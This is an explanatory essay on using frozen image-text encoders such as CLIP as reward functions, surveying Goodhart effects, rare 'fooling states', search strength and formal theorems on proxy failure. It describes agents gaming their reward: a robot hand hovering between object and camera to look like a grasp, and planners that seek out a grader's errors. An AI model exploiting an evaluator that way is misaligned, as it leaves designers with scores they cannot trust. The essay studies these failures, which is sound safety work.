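In the last column, the expected value rises until the agent searches a few thousand states, then collapses. These values are averages over many runs. Individual runs would look more reassuring to a designer, because at 10,000 states, 99 out of 100 still end in good states, which are better than those reached with less search.

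Suppose a better encoder makes fooling states a hundred times rarer, so that $q$ is one in 100 million. The chance of failure when the agent searches a million states drops from 63% to 1%, but it returns to 63% when the agent searches 100 million. The better encoder lets the agent search a hundred times as many states at the same risk, but the risk still rises with further search.

Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so its errors can't grow without limit. But the bound doesn't stop the agent from choosing a fooling state, because that state only has to score higher than the others the agent finds, and it can do that with a score well below 1.

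The true value in this example ends up far below that of a random state, which cannot happen if error and value are independent. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise, and adds that without independence the chosen state can be worse than random even if the scores are unbiased. Fooling states break independence because their errors are largest where the true value is lowest. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails for real reward models too. One reason, given for plans in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, is that more complicated or more optimized plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

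Some evidence suggests that learned rewards differ from true rewards by more than noise. Gao and colleagues note that if noise were the only difference, the true reward would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments with language models, the true reward rose and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to states unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model could learn to reward length itself, and would keep doing so after extra length stopped helping.

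### Why a correlation can't tell the two cases apart

To find out which case applies, an evaluator might label 5,000 random states and measure the correlation between the labels and the proxy. If $q$ is one in a million, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the 5,000 is a fooling state. The evaluator will then measure a correlation of 0.80, give or take 0.01, whether or not fooling states exist.

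Labeling more states does little to expose fooling states through correlation, which would only fall from 0.800 to 0.795 even if it were computed over every possible state. EPIC distance has the same weakness, as in the earlier example with 10,000 images. Looking for fooling states directly would make more sense, but if they make up a millionth of all states, an evaluator would have to label about three million random states to have a 95% chance of finding one. The agent's behavior may also make fooling states more common than they were in the evaluator's sample.

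### Random search and directed search

So far the agent has drawn its states at random. Most real systems instead use earlier scores to decide where to look next, which can take far fewer tries.

Suppose a state consists of 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether an arm is raised or a lamp is on, and the encoder embeds exactly one combination wrongly. There are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, so random search will need roughly a million tries. Now suppose the proxy rises a little with each feature that matches that combination. An agent can start from any state, flip each feature in turn, and keep only the flips that raise the proxy. It will reach that combination after scoring at most 21 states.

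Making the fooling state rarer barely slows down an agent that follows the score. With 27 features instead of 20, the fooling combination is 128 times rarer, so random search needs 128 times as many tries, but this agent needs only seven more. But if the proxy's score doesn't rise until all the features are right, following it is no better than guessing. How much directed search helps therefore depends on whether the scores of nearby states lead towards the error. Encoders are supposed to give similar inputs similar embeddings, so it would be surprising if those scores were no guide at all.

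Kwa and colleagues tried both approaches on a 7-billion-parameter reward model for language models. They first scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Because sampling is inefficient at finding extremes, they then ran a search using the reward model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the score. After 1,000 rounds, or about eight hours, the search had found a text that scored 2.24, compared with the chatbot's average of 0.33. The chatbot would produce this text about once in $10^{582}$ tries.

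Random sampling would never turn up a text that rare, but it could turn up other texts that score as well. Kwa and colleagues calculate that selecting high-scoring samples would gain far more reward than the directed search did for the same departure from the chatbot's normal behavior, and they read their results as consistent with light-tailed errors. The experiment therefore gives a good idea of how far directed search can move a chatbot from its normal behavior, and its results are somewhat reassuring about how bad this reward model's errors were.

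Reinforcement learning is also a directed search. Gao and colleagues compared it with best-of-N using KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N this distance is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 only increases it from about 6 to 10. Best-of-N always searches near the starting policy. In reinforcement learning each update starts from where the last one ended, and the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. The distance alone doesn't determine how much harm the search does, since a policy can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the reward. Gao and colleagues accordingly warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. But a policy that moves step by step can reach behavior that the starting policy would essentially never have produced.

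The planners described earlier fall in between. They sample near their best candidates so far, so 8,000 samples can take them further than 8,000 random draws would.

### What the disagreement turns on

People who trust larger encoders and people who don't could agree on all of this arithmetic, but they disagree about three assumptions behind it.

One question is whether fooling states exist for a given encoder and goal. Searches for adversarial inputs and formal results about fixed objectives both bear on this. A larger encoder might have many fewer fooling states, and might even have none among the states that matter. A robot with a small workspace can reach only a limited number of meaningfully different states, and if none of those is a fooling state, no amount of search will find one.

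The agent must also be able to reach the states where the embedding is wrong. An agent with a robot arm can't set the pixels of an adversarial image directly. It has to move real objects until the camera records something that scores well. Physics, the robot's joints and the length of an episode limit what it can do. These limits weaken as agents become more capable, because an agent with better control, more time or access to tools can reach more states.

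FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about AI systems that depend on flawed helper models. It predicts that exploitation is more likely when the main system is optimized for a signal from the helper, and when the main system has more ability and computing power. An encoder that supplies an agent's entire reward is at the highest risk by the first criterion.

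The third is whether encoders improve faster than search does. For random search, the expected number of fooling states among those the agent looks at is $Nq$. If each generation of encoders makes fooling states ten times rarer while each generation of agents searches a hundred times as many states, this number grows tenfold per generation. If fooling states instead become a hundred times rarer while agents search ten times as many states, it shrinks tenfold, and larger encoders make the objective safer over time. The example with 27 features suggests that directed search makes this comparison much less favorable to the encoder, because a small increase in search can cancel a large decrease in $q$.

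### Different situations, identical images

Some errors don't depend on the quality of the encoder. Even a perfect encoder has to give two states the same score if they produce the same image. For example, a single photograph of an upright pole doesn't show whether the pole is at rest or about to fall.

In the best-known real case, a robot hand appeared to grasp an object but was just between the object and the camera. The case comes from a joint project in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents with a reward learned from human judgments. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal.

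This system did not use a frozen encoder, but its problem came from the image and would have affected any judge. The people could presumably tell a grasp from a near miss when the difference was visible, and in these clips it wasn't. The researchers solved this without changing the judges, by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to estimate. The natural equivalent for an embedding-based objective would be a second camera or a touch sensor, not a larger encoder.

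It might seem that a good enough encoder could at least give ambiguous images a cautious score. Suppose that in the evaluator's test data, 95% of images with the hand in front of the object show a real grasp and 5% show an empty hand. If a real grasp is worth 1 and an empty hand −1, the best possible score for such an image is the average:

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9$$

That score is correct on average for the test data. But if an agent finds it easier to hover in front of the object than to grip it, its hand will be empty every time, and the true value of its behavior will be −1. The score is now wrong in every case because the agent has changed how often each situation produces the image.

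### Goals that leave something out

A sentence, like a camera view, can omit what matters. Krakovna and colleagues compare such cases to a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies another student's answers, which satisfies the literal goal but not its purpose.

Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms for an owner who values each clean room equally. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no increase in the robot's reward can make the house worse overall. The kitchen may stay dirty, but the robot never gives up two rooms to gain one. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. They conclude that leaving out details is fine as long as all the omitted details together matter less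 than any single detail the goal includes.

Goal sentences for real robots probably fail this condition often. For example, "A robot putting the cup on the shelf" doesn't mention the vase next to the cup, and the owner may care more about the vase. A larger encoder could help a little, because it has learned from captions what usually goes together, and pictures of tidy shelves rarely include broken vases. But it can't infer a preference that is in neither the sentence nor the usual associations, such as which of two similar cups the owner wanted moved.

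### Agents that maximize a grader's output

These examples assume that the agent finds fooling states by accident, while looking for high scores. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), TurnTrout (the researcher Alex Turner) argues that the problem is built into the design. He considers an AI with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. If the actor's only aim is a high score, a plan that tricks the grader serves that aim as well as a good plan does, and often better, so the designer has built an actor that looks for the grader's mistakes.

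Turner illustrates this with a child whose mother wants him to work hard at school. If the child cares about working hard, he will keep doing so as he gets smarter. If he cares only about his mother's evaluation of his work, he will behave the same way at first, but as he learns more about her, he'll discover ways to improve her evaluation without working, and by his own standards he has no reason to avoid them. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length, so a grader that has to be right about every plan has an enormous number of chances to be wrong.

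The argument directly concerns only agents that choose their actions by maximizing a grader's output, not agents that merely received a grader's scores during training. A planner that searches for the action sequence with the lowest embedding distance is clearly of the first type. The CLIP humanoid is a less clear case, because training on a score doesn't guarantee that the finished policy aims at the score. But its training process did search for high scores, so the worked cases above still apply to it.

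Commenters on the essay objected that planning is very useful, so someone will have to find out how to get its benefits safely unless it turns out to be ineffective or people agree not to build planners. Another commenter doubted that considering fewer plans solves the problem, since a limited search can also find a bad one. For example, people search only a few of their possible thoughts, and some still join cults.

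Turner replied that planning itself is not the problem, and that the size of the risk matters. An agent that cares about diamonds and can think about its own thinking, for example, has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it, because those plans produce fewer diamonds. The follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, proposes giving the agent values that guide its choices rather than having it maximize any score. Whether anyone can reliably instill such values is a separate problem, and a slightly wrong value could also lead a capable agent to outcomes its designers would reject. The proposal offers little to a planner whose only objective is embedding distance, because such a planner has no other standard by which to reject a state that scores well.

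A more direct reply is that a grader only needs to be right about the plans a particular agent can find and carry out, not every conceivable plan. In the worked example, an encoder with one fooling state in a million was safe enough for an agent that tried a hundred random states. Turner's argument doesn't establish a threshold where that stops being true, but it does give a reason to expect that an agent maximizing the score will find the errors within its reach sooner than random testing would.

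## Do formal results show that every fixed objective eventually fails?

Formal results do not show that every fixed objective eventually fails. Some theorems prove failure under particular assumptions, only some of which embedding-based objectives meet. Others prove only that a bad objective can look accurate. Marklund and colleagues come closest to a general proof by calculating how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain before a fully informed agent can safely maximize it.

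### How much information a proxy needs

In the model, the designer's true reward for every possible outcome is between −1 and 1. An outcome can be as detailed as a full record of what a robot observes over its working life. The designer fixes a proxy reward before knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

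Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is an agent whose policy reflects no information, which is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid controlled by an untrained network falls over and stays down. The second is a capable agent that maximizes an uninformed reward, such as an untrained network's score for each camera image. This agent is very good at bringing about arbitrary outcomes, and they expect it to do much worse than the first. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two baselines. They assume the gap between the baselines is large, which is plausible for an agent with a lot of power over its surroundings.

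The theorem also depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome and $V$ the safety threshold. Let $b$ be the average true reward from maximizing an uninformed reward, plus half a standard deviation. By Theorem 1, if the agent's expected true reward reaches $V$, then

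$$I(R;\hat{R}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d(V\,\|\,b)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\hat{R}$, in bits. A designer who specifies the proxy in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right, $d$ is the KL divergence between two weighted coins:

$$d(V\,\|\,b) = V\log_2\frac{V}{b} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-b}$$

With $V = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, this is about 2.33 bits. The proxy needs about 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes) if $p$ is one in a million, and about 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) if $p$ is one in a trillion.

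A simplified case in the paper explains the division by $p$. All outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the top-scoring outcome in that group, but the designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first in a large share of the groups. If 1% of outcomes are good, ranking a good one first half the time takes at least 2.33 bits per group. The groups' rewards are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another. Marklund and colleagues describe the result as a contingency plan, a long list of acceptable outcomes in case the first ones prove impossible.

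Attainability can easily be tiny. Suppose 40 yes-or-no facts about the environment each leave a trace in the outcome, and the designer can predict none of them. Any one outcome is then attainable under only one of the $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations. Each further fact doubles the number of combinations.

Making an encoder larger isn't enough to keep up with this doubling, because twice as many parameters make room for only one more unpredictable fact. The largest CLIP model that Baumli and colleagues tested has 1.4 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each hold about 22 billion bits. Even if every bit described human preferences, the model would be too small once $p$ dropped below about one in ten billion, which corresponds to roughly 33 unpredictable facts.

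For a narrow task in a known environment, however, the theorem requires very few bits. The researchers who trained the kneeling humanoid knew which simulator it would act in, and a capable agent could reliably make it kneel there. With $p = 1$, the bound is 2.3 bits. This is only a minimum, so 2.3 bits might not be enough, but the theorem provides no argument against using CLIP rewards for poses in a known simulator.

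Enabling an agent to bring about more outcomes raises $p$ and so, unexpectedly, lowers the bound, because an agent that can reach any outcome needs only the top-ranked one to be good. But the proxy has to get that outcome right, and nobody trains an encoder to do so. CLIP's training, for example, spreads its capacity over hundreds of millions of captions.

### What if values generalize?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one image of a kneeling robot is good reveals nothing about an almost identical image. Anyone who uses an embedding as a reward assumes instead that images with nearby embeddings have similar value. To the extent that they do, Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

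Marklund and colleagues address generalization in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have exactly the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form as before, but $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

How much this helps depends on what the designer can't predict. Suppose a robot might have to kneel in front of any of a million backgrounds. Each particular image has an attainability of one in a million, but kneeling in front of some background is possible everywhere. If the background doesn't matter to the designer, grouping the images cuts the requirement from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

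Marklund and colleagues expect generalization to help much less than this. Their calculation assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, so a group of them is no easier to reach than a single member. That is reasonable if the members differ only in details the agent controls, such as the angle of a finger, but wrong if they differ in their backgrounds. Ignoring irrelevant differences between scenes is a large part of what people want from an encoder. CLIP does this unreliably, since the kneeling agent's success depended heavily on the scene's colors and the camera position.

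Values could also follow a pattern across groups. In the example with 40 unpredictable facts, the true reward might be a sum of 40 separate contributions, so 40 numbers would describe it completely. At 16 bits each, that is 640 bits instead of 2.3 trillion. Most real goals probably fall between full independence and a simple sum. The theorems give no figure for that middle range, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to future work.

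If values do generalize, a weaker conclusion still holds. Someone has to specify each case where people's preferences differ from the pattern an encoder has learned, and a more varied environment has more of these cases to miss. Grouping by appearance can also add errors. In the earlier doorway example, it would put good and bad positions in the same group, which Theorem 2 assumes doesn't happen.

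### What if pretraining supplies the bits?

Another reply is that the bound holds but is not hard to meet. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, and it would need only one relevant bit from every 170 pairs to collect 2.3 million bits about human preferences. The theorem's requirement applies to the total bits in the finished proxy, regardless of their source, so bits from pretraining count toward it. A forum post, *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), makes the similar but broader claim that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago.

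This reply works much better for millions of bits than for trillions. To reach 2.3 trillion, each pair would have to supply about 5,800 bits about preferences, or roughly 730 characters of non-redundant text. Images contain far more bits than that, but most of them concern things like light and texture. Captions tend to describe a scene without indicating how much anyone would mind it. So pretraining might meet the requirement when $p$ is one in a million, but at one in a trillion it would depend heavily on generalization.

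The information also has to affect the score. CLIP may well distinguish a broken vase from an intact one, but an image's similarity to "a robot putting the cup on the shelf" may hardly change when the vase breaks. The designer also directly specifies very little. The phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling" has 25 characters, or 200 bits in a standard text encoding, so everything else the designer wants has to follow from what people usually mean by such phrases.

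### Limited optimization can still help

Theorem 3 concerns agents that follow the proxy only partly. Marklund and colleagues start from a uniform distribution $P_0$ over the best uninformed policies and then apply optimization pressure $\lambda$, which shifts probability towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward $\hat{f}(\pi)$:

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat{f}(\pi)}$$

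At $\lambda = 0$ the agent ignores the proxy. The theorem covers finite sets of policies and outcomes, and assumes that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. Under these conditions, for any information budget, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and a positive level of pressure at which optimizing the proxy beats every uninformed policy. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

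The proof uses a deliberately poor proxy, equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number $\eta$, plus random noise. As pressure first rises above zero, the agent's expected true reward grows at the rate

$$\eta \;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_{\pi}\, f(\pi)\big]$$

where $f(\pi)$ is a policy's expected true reward and the variance is taken over the starting policies. The rate is positive because the noise favors good and bad policies equally often, which leaves the weak signal to tip the balance.

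The theorem gives no general way to find the point at which further optimization does harm. It does add a reason for caution about the 2023 results, because lightly optimizing even a very poor proxy can be better than not optimizing.

### Nearly perfect proxies that still fail

The bound from Marklund and colleagues concerns average performance, whereas Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show only that some bad proxy exists. They model human value as a continuous function from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. A proxy passes their test if it rarely differs from human value by more than some tolerance on states drawn from a test distribution. They prove that however strict the test, some proxy passes it and still leads a strong enough optimizer to the worst state. They construct such a proxy by adding a spike to the true values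 at the worst state, thin enough to pass the test. The spike plays the same role as the rare fooling states described earlier.

Cross and colleagues point out that this proxy isn't particularly natural and that they have shown nothing about how likely training is to produce it. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on test accuracy alone, but it doesn't establish whether real encoders have such spikes.

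Their result for a finite number of states is more reassuring when people consider some of those states perfect. No state can score above 1, so a bad state can at most tie with a perfect state that the proxy scores correctly. If people distinguish at least three levels of value, a proxy that leads every possible optimizer to the worst outcome must give wrong scores to all the perfect states and at least one other. If 10,000 states in a million are perfect, that means at least 10,001 wrong scores, or just over 1%.

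Goal images resemble this case, because an image identical to the goal has distance zero, the lowest possible. But a robot will rarely reproduce the goal image exactly, and a different situation may produce the same image. Text goals lack even this protection, because an image of the right pose is not guaranteed to have the highest possible similarity to the text.

A small error can also do harm when no rare state is involved. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a terminal goal worth $M$, but must then spend a very long time in a state worth nothing. It can instead stay at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards something else and is worth −1 to people per time step. If the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of $M/20$ per step there, the agent never leaves. With $M = 100$ and a wait of 10,000 steps, the terminal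 goal is worth about 0.01 per step, while the proxy gives 5 per step for staying put.

Similarity scores give this kind of partial credit whenever an unfinished task looks much like a finished one. The CLIP humanoid received reward at every step, so a similar agent could in principle collect more reward by holding an almost correct pose for the whole episode than by attempting a better pose that takes time to reach. Baumli and colleagues used a yes-or-no reward, which avoids this particular incentive because the episode ends at the first reward.

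### When is hacking impossible?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. This is a stricter standard than good performance at the optimum. They prove that when the agent can choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same or both rank all policies identically.

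Suppose an agent can choose a policy at random at the start and stick to it, and that the proxy and true rewards agree on the best and worst policies. Suppose also that, by the proxy, some other policy is as good as a 70% chance of the best policy and a 30% chance of the worst, but by the true reward it is only as good as a 50% chance of each. A 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst is then worse than this policy by the proxy but better by the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must match for every policy, in which case both rewards give the same ranking.

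The conclusion still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies. For any finite list of policies, though, some unhackable proxy ranks them differently from the true reward, for example by treating two of them as equal. A planner that compares 8,000 action sequences has a finite list, but the theorem gives no reason to think that embedding distance is one of the unhackable proxies.

By this definition almost any encoder is hackable, because ranking two policies of nearly equal value in the wrong order is enough. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is to underrate some complicated good behavior that the agent would never have found. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Their theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee for an imperfect encoder, but it can't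 be used to tell a good encoder from a bad one.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. They study proxies that depend on only some of these attributes. Resources in the model are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another.

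One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Moving resources towards those two raises utility at first, to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the proxy keeps rising until the system is at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

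The loss in this example is modest, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall very low. Every proxy that omits such an attribute then eventually fails, whatever algorithm optimizes it.

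An embedding fits this model only partly. It does omit anything the camera can't see, but most visible things affect it at least slightly, so for those the problem is more often a wrong weight than a missing attribute. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the model leaves out proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than human values.

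Cross and colleagues prove a result for proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rate. For example, a restaurant's AI might value both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet serve as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. The outcome is therefore no worse than the worst such state the world allows, so wrong weights do little harm if all of these states are acceptable. Embeddings don't guarantee even this much. For example, if the goal photo shows a messy room, tidying the room moves the robot's view further from the goal.

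### Does bounded similarity prevent the worst failures?

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which rules out the heavy tails in the theorems of Kwa and colleagues. They call a quantity $X$ heavy-tailed if very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If $X$ can't exceed some limit, the probability is zero beyond it and the condition fails.

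Their theorems show how heavy tails can make a penalty on KL divergence ineffective. A policy can behave normally almost all the time and get an enormous score in rare cases, which raises its average proxy reward without moving it far from the starting policy. For example, scoring 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand adds about 1 to the average. Cosine similarity is bounded, so the same strategy adds at most 0.002. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents what they call catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward gets no better than under the starting policy.

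But the bound also means that one reassuring theorem doesn't apply. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization can raise the true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of that value. The theorem requires a true value with no upper bound, and a bounded score can't be the sum of such a value and an independent error.

No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, because it accepts only finitely many inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call errors effectively heavy-tailed if they can be large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern within their range. For similarity scores, an error that is small in absolute terms may be large enough, because a state that fools the encoder only has to outscore the other states the agent finds.

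Light-tailed errors can also make the search fail if they depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. States within one standard deviation of the mean get noisy scores, with errors of standard deviation 2, and all other states get exact scores. About one draw in a billion has a true value above 6, but in more than one in a thousand, error pushes the score of a state near the mean above 6. Nearly all the top-scoring states are therefore near the mean, and selecting for even higher scores doesn't raise their true value above 1.

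Dependence between value and error doesn't by itself determine whether an objective fails, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption and finds only the benign form of the law when value and error are jointly normal. When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the value, it finds the strong form, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* defines as the case where too much optimization harms the goal instead of merely failing to help.

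### What the theorems establish and what they assume

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Marklund and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | Fully informed agent; independent rewards across outcomes or groups | A proxy with too few bits leads to catastrophic performance on average |
| Marklund and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Starting policies that differ in true value | Some imperfect proxy helps under limited pressure |
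| Cross and colleagues, continuous states | Only the proxy's error rate on test states is known | Some proxy that passes the test leads to the worst state |
| Skalse and colleagues | Finite environment; all random policies available | An informative proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Limited resources; an omitted attribute that can fall very low | Enough optimization makes people worse off |
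| Kwa and colleagues | Heavy-tailed errors | High proxy reward can come with no gain in true reward |

The predictions of failure most relevant to embedding-based objectives come from Marklund and colleagues and from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Both depend on how much of what people value has no effect on the score, either because nobody could specify it in advance or because the proxy omits it. A larger encoder weakens these arguments to the extent that its similarity scores respond to more of what people value, including in states that an optimizer would seek out. No theorem establishes how far real encoders do this, so researchers have to measure it.

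## Are larger encoders closer to human judgement and harder to fool?

Larger encoders are more robust to visible changes to an image, such as a mask or a color shift. Their similarity scores match human judgement in some tests but not in others, and their training usually matters more than their size. When researchers searched for tiny changes that would fool ordinary CLIP models, accuracy fell to 0% for all four models they tried, including one nearly three times as large as the rest.

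### Do large models converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives a general reason to hope that large encoders will come to share human concepts. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the world behind the data. Part of the argument is that if a best representation exists, larger networks can get closer to it, so they should end up close to each other. The paper also argues that the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer representations suit all of them. If human concepts describe the same world, a large enough encoder might end up close to them too.

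To compare two models, Huh and colleagues list the $k$ nearest neighbors of each of $n$ images according to each model, and compute the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbors of image $i$ in models A and B. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks overlapped more with each other. Better language models, which received captions instead of images, also overlapped more with vision models. But that score only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

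Researchers now disagree about what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that wider networks look more similar by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both by shuffling the image-caption pairs to measure how high scores get by chance. For a measure based on all pairwise similarities, the correction lowered the correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart items are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, likewise found that the trend flattened as they required closer agreement on distances. However,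 Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove a trend when applied to the best-matching layers, and they consider it an open question whether distances converge.

An agent that picks the state closest to its goal only needs an encoder that ranks states in the right order. When outcomes are uncertain, the distances themselves also matter. Suppose one plan reliably ends at distance 2 from the goal, while another ends at distance 1 or 4 with equal probability. The risky plan averages 2.5, so the agent chooses the reliable one. If another encoder gives the worst outcome a distance of 2.5 instead of 4, the order stays the same, but the risky plan now averages 1.75 and the agent chooses it instead.

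A strong optimizer also depends on fine distinctions, because it chooses among many states that look close to the goal. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) made the comparison finer in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbors among 15 million images instead of 1,024. The overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. CLIP trains its two encoders together, so this doesn't show that its text goals fail in the same way. Comparisons between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, are more relevant to image goals. Those pairs had a much higher overlap, 0.35 to 0.62, but still disagreed on many close neighbors.

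Even full convergence might not produce a good reward. Huh and colleagues work out an idealized case in which the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ converges, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together in time. Observations are similar in this sense if they occur together more often than chance would predict. A vase just before it breaks and the same vase just afterwards occur very close together, so they would count as similar, although their owner would strongly prefer one to the other.

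### Do larger networks judge similarity as people do?

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people, using 1.46 million answers that an earlier project had collected from 5,301 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the odd one out. For a network, the researchers took the two images with the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the odd one out. Guessing would match people 33% of the time, and because people often disagree with each other, the highest achievable accuracy is about 67%.

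Accuracy on this test had no relationship with the number of parameters and a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. But networks with the same architecture and different training objectives gave substantially different results.

Scores rose considerably after a simple adjustment, in which the researchers trained a matrix $W$ on some of the human answers and compared $Wx_i$ with $Wx_j$ instead of the embeddings $x_i$ and $x_j$ themselves. With this adjustment, CLIP and other models trained on large and varied datasets reached 60% to 61.5%, ahead of those trained on ImageNet alone. The image-text models among them had similar scores despite training on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap.

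The matrix changes how much each direction in the embedding counts, as the goal-baseline correction for the CLIP humanoid did with two sentences. Its success suggests that the embeddings contain much of what people use to judge similarity, but give it the wrong weight. A reward based on plain cosine similarity keeps the original weights. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that different networks' distances for the same 1,854 images typically had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5, and that fitting the networks to human answers made them much more alike. A good score after fitting is therefore weak evidence of how good a frozen encoder's distances would be as a reward for an agent.

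Newer encoders still have trouble with broad categories. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested comparisons between very different kinds of things separately from comparisons within a category. On the broad comparisons, pretrained models matched the majority human answer only 36% to 57% of the time. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds. If a reward relied on such an encoder, errors like this could create fooling states.

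The team then fitted a large model to human answers, used it to label many more image triplets, and fine-tuned other models on those labels. This raised their accuracy on the broad comparisons to 66–69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that is presumably much larger, roughly matched or slightly beat the better pretrained vision models but did clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

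Two 2026 papers on more recent models report mixed results. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds that vision models generally agree with people less on broad similarity than on fine similarity. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) finds that in most model families, larger versions agreed with people more, both on odd-one-out questions and on choices between two images. That paper trains its own similarity measure on odd-one-out answers, so its results may differ from the 2022 ones partly because size helps a model learn from human judgments. The trained measure also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Gemini received all three images at once and the measure compared only two at a time.

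### What happens when someone searches for errors?

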